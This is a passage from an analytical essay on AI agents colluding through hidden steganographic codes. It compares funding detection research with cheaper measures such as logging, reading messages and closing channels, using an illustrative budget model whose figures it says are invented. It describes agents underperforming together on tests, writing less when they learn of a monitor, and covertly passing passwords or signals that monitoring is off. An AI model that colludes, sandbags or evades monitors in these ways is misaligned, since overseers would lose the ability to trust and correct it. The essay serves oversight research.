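Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, because other developers might go further than OpenAI. Such a standard would preserve overseers' best chance of seeing AI systems prepare a code, without anyone having to build a code detector.

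Researchers who study hidden messages have asked for modest measures. Karpov cites Hammond and co-authors' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) on the danger of covert collusion, but concludes that monitoring for prompted steganographic reasoning is "not yet required". He asks for continuous evaluation, training experiments, and monitors of varying strength. Dineen and colleagues want developers to give agents time to adapt to a defence when testing it.

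Of the 116 papers in Chu's survey, 26 concern attacks on multi-agent systems and on the wider ecosystem of agents and tools. Chu sorted the papers by the part of the system under threat and by how quickly the threat develops. Slow threats to coordination, ecosystem and governance fill six of the 28 cells in his grid, or 21%, but received only 6.3% of the assignments of papers to cells. He found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions, which would include a message board that remains after the agents that wrote on it are gone. The counts are approximate because one person did the coding, and they miss any response to the summer's incidents because the search ended in April 2026.

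Little is public about how funders weigh these subjects. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for a project on detecting whether a model can reason steganographically, described in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani et al., December 2026). The grant shows that Coefficient Giving considers the subject worth funding, but not how it ranks the subject against better record-keeping or isolation.

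### The case for working on hidden messages now

The first argument is that detection tools need lead time. Methods that could detect hidden codes, such as probes and the steganographic gap, exist mainly as small experiments, and making them dependable could take years. Models' abilities can improve faster than that. The share of instructions about their own reasoning that OpenAI's models followed rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 to 60.9% for Astra, the latest model, with one model, Sol, in between.

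But early work may study the wrong codes. Much research on detection relies on codes that the researchers planted, and a detector built to find messages spelled out in first letters may be useless against whatever later models devise. This is a serious objection to building detectors but a weaker one to measuring abilities, because a test of whether two agents can pass on a secret remains useful whatever code they choose.

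Supporters also argue that a developer who waits for an incident before investing may wait for ever, because collusion hidden by a successful code produces no incident that anyone recognises. The best reply is that colluding systems usually have to act eventually, and most of OpenAI's alerts in 2026 came from actions.

The reply works for a break-in but fails for deliberate underperformance. A detector for coded messages would not help with underperformance either, because agents that recognise the same test can underperform together without any message. The argument from missing warnings still holds for a narrower class of cases, in which one agent must inform another and the result goes unnoticed for a while, such as a leaked password or a signal that monitoring is off.

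The third argument is that pressure to hide will grow as developers read more and close more channels, as Motwani and colleagues' payoff model implies. But agents can respond in other ways. Several of the models Zeng and Rudzicz tested accepted a secret tool less often when they believed someone could check. When Astra was told of a monitor, it wrote less instead of writing in code. If silence and shared habits are easier than steganography, agents under pressure will turn to those first, and efforts to find codes will miss them. Silence doesn't work when one agent knows something the other needs, so here too the argument is strongest for transfers of information.

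### The case for other defences first

The best-documented failures of 2026 were failures to read plain messages or to act on them. Plain cases are also the easiest to find, but at least one of these failures led to a break-in at another company.

Many of the remedies are also cheap. A developer can erase shared stores between runs, staff the address to which agents send reports, and instruct responders to stop an evaluation when supposedly isolated agents are exchanging messages. But developers have their own reasons to pay for these measures, which weakens the case for spending research money on them. OpenAI, for example, extended its monitoring within two months of the July attack. A foundation achieves nothing by paying for what a company would have done anyway, though smaller developers that haven't had a scandal may still need encouragement. Full monitoring is not cheap, however. OpenAI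 says that monitoring Astra's external traffic has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

The last argument is that keeping records, closing channels and auditing outcomes work against several routes, while a detector of hidden codes works against one. Chu offers a formal objection to relying on this breadth. He divides an agent system into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. By this reasoning, a monitor of tool calls cannot replace one that interprets the messages agents send each other.

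The theorem assumes that attacks stay in the layer where they start, but Chu describes attacks that cross layers. Collusion also tends to cross layers, because a message between agents matters only once it changes what one of them does. An outcome audit can detect that change, but the more damaging objection is that it may do so too late.

### Two budgets compared

Suppose a developer has $10 million to spend on detecting collusion. A wide budget spends all of it on recording, reading, closing channels and following up alerts. A split budget spends half on those measures and half on research into detecting hidden codes. The figures here are invented because nobody has published the costs and returns needed for a real comparison. They are meant to show how the ranking of the two budgets depends on the figures chosen.

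Let h be the share of collusion attempts that use a hidden code. Let r be the chance that the developer records and reads an attempt and would act on it if the reader recognised it. A reader recognises 80% of plain attempts and a share d of hidden ones. The share of all attempts that the developer catches is then

r · [0.8 · (1 − h) + d · h].

Assume that r starts at 20%. The wide budget raises it to 60% and leaves d at 2%. The split budget raises r to only 45%, since the first millions buy the most, but lifts d to 30%:

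- Wide: 0.60 · [0.8 · (1 − h) + 0.02 · h] = 0.480 − 0.468h
- Split: 0.45 · [0.8 · (1 − h) + 0.30 · h] = 0.360 − 0.225h

Splitting the budget to include research on hidden codes catches more attempts than the wide budget only if more than about 49% of attempts use such codes (h = 0.120/0.243). If a tenth of attempts use a code, the wide budget catches 43% of all attempts and the split budget 34%.

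If the developer already reads nearly everything and r starts at 80%, more money raises r only slightly, to 85% under the wide budget and 83% under the split budget. The totals become 0.680 − 0.663h and 0.664 − 0.415h, which are equal when h is about 6%. With a tenth of attempts in code, the split budget now catches more overall, 62.3% compared with 61.4%. The totals differ by less than a percentage point, but the split budget catches 25% of the attempts in code, while the wide budget catches under 2%.

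The ranking therefore turns on how much recording, reading and follow-up the developer has already paid for. It also depends on whether the research succeeds. The next table gives the share of attempts that would have to be hidden for the split budget to win, if failed research leaves d at 2%:

| Starting value of r | Research certain to work | One chance in two | One chance in four |
|---|---|---|---|
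| 20% | 49% | 67% | 81% |
| 80% | 6% | 12% | 22% |

Judging by its account of how it monitors Astra, OpenAI is closer to the second row if its staff follow up the alerts. A developer that watches only part of its agents' work belongs in the first row.

Accounting for severity can also reverse the ranking, because counting attempts gives a leaked encryption key the same weight as a shared quiz answer. In the first case, where a tenth of attempts are in code and research is certain to work, splitting the budget would be better if a hidden attempt did at least nine times as much damage as a plain one. Hidden attempts might well be worse on average, because agents have little reason to hide trivial ones, but there are no data on this.

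The model also treats h, the share of attempts that are hidden, as fixed, but better reading may lead agents to hide more. That share could rise as a developer moves from the first row to the second, so it would be unwise for the developer to wait until it reaches the second row to start the research.

The comparison between reading logs and researching hidden messages assumes a single developer spending to protect itself. Paying to read logs protects only the developer that does it, while any developer can use a published method for detecting codes. An outside funder could therefore reasonably pay for research on hidden messages even if each developer should still spend its own next million on reading its logs.
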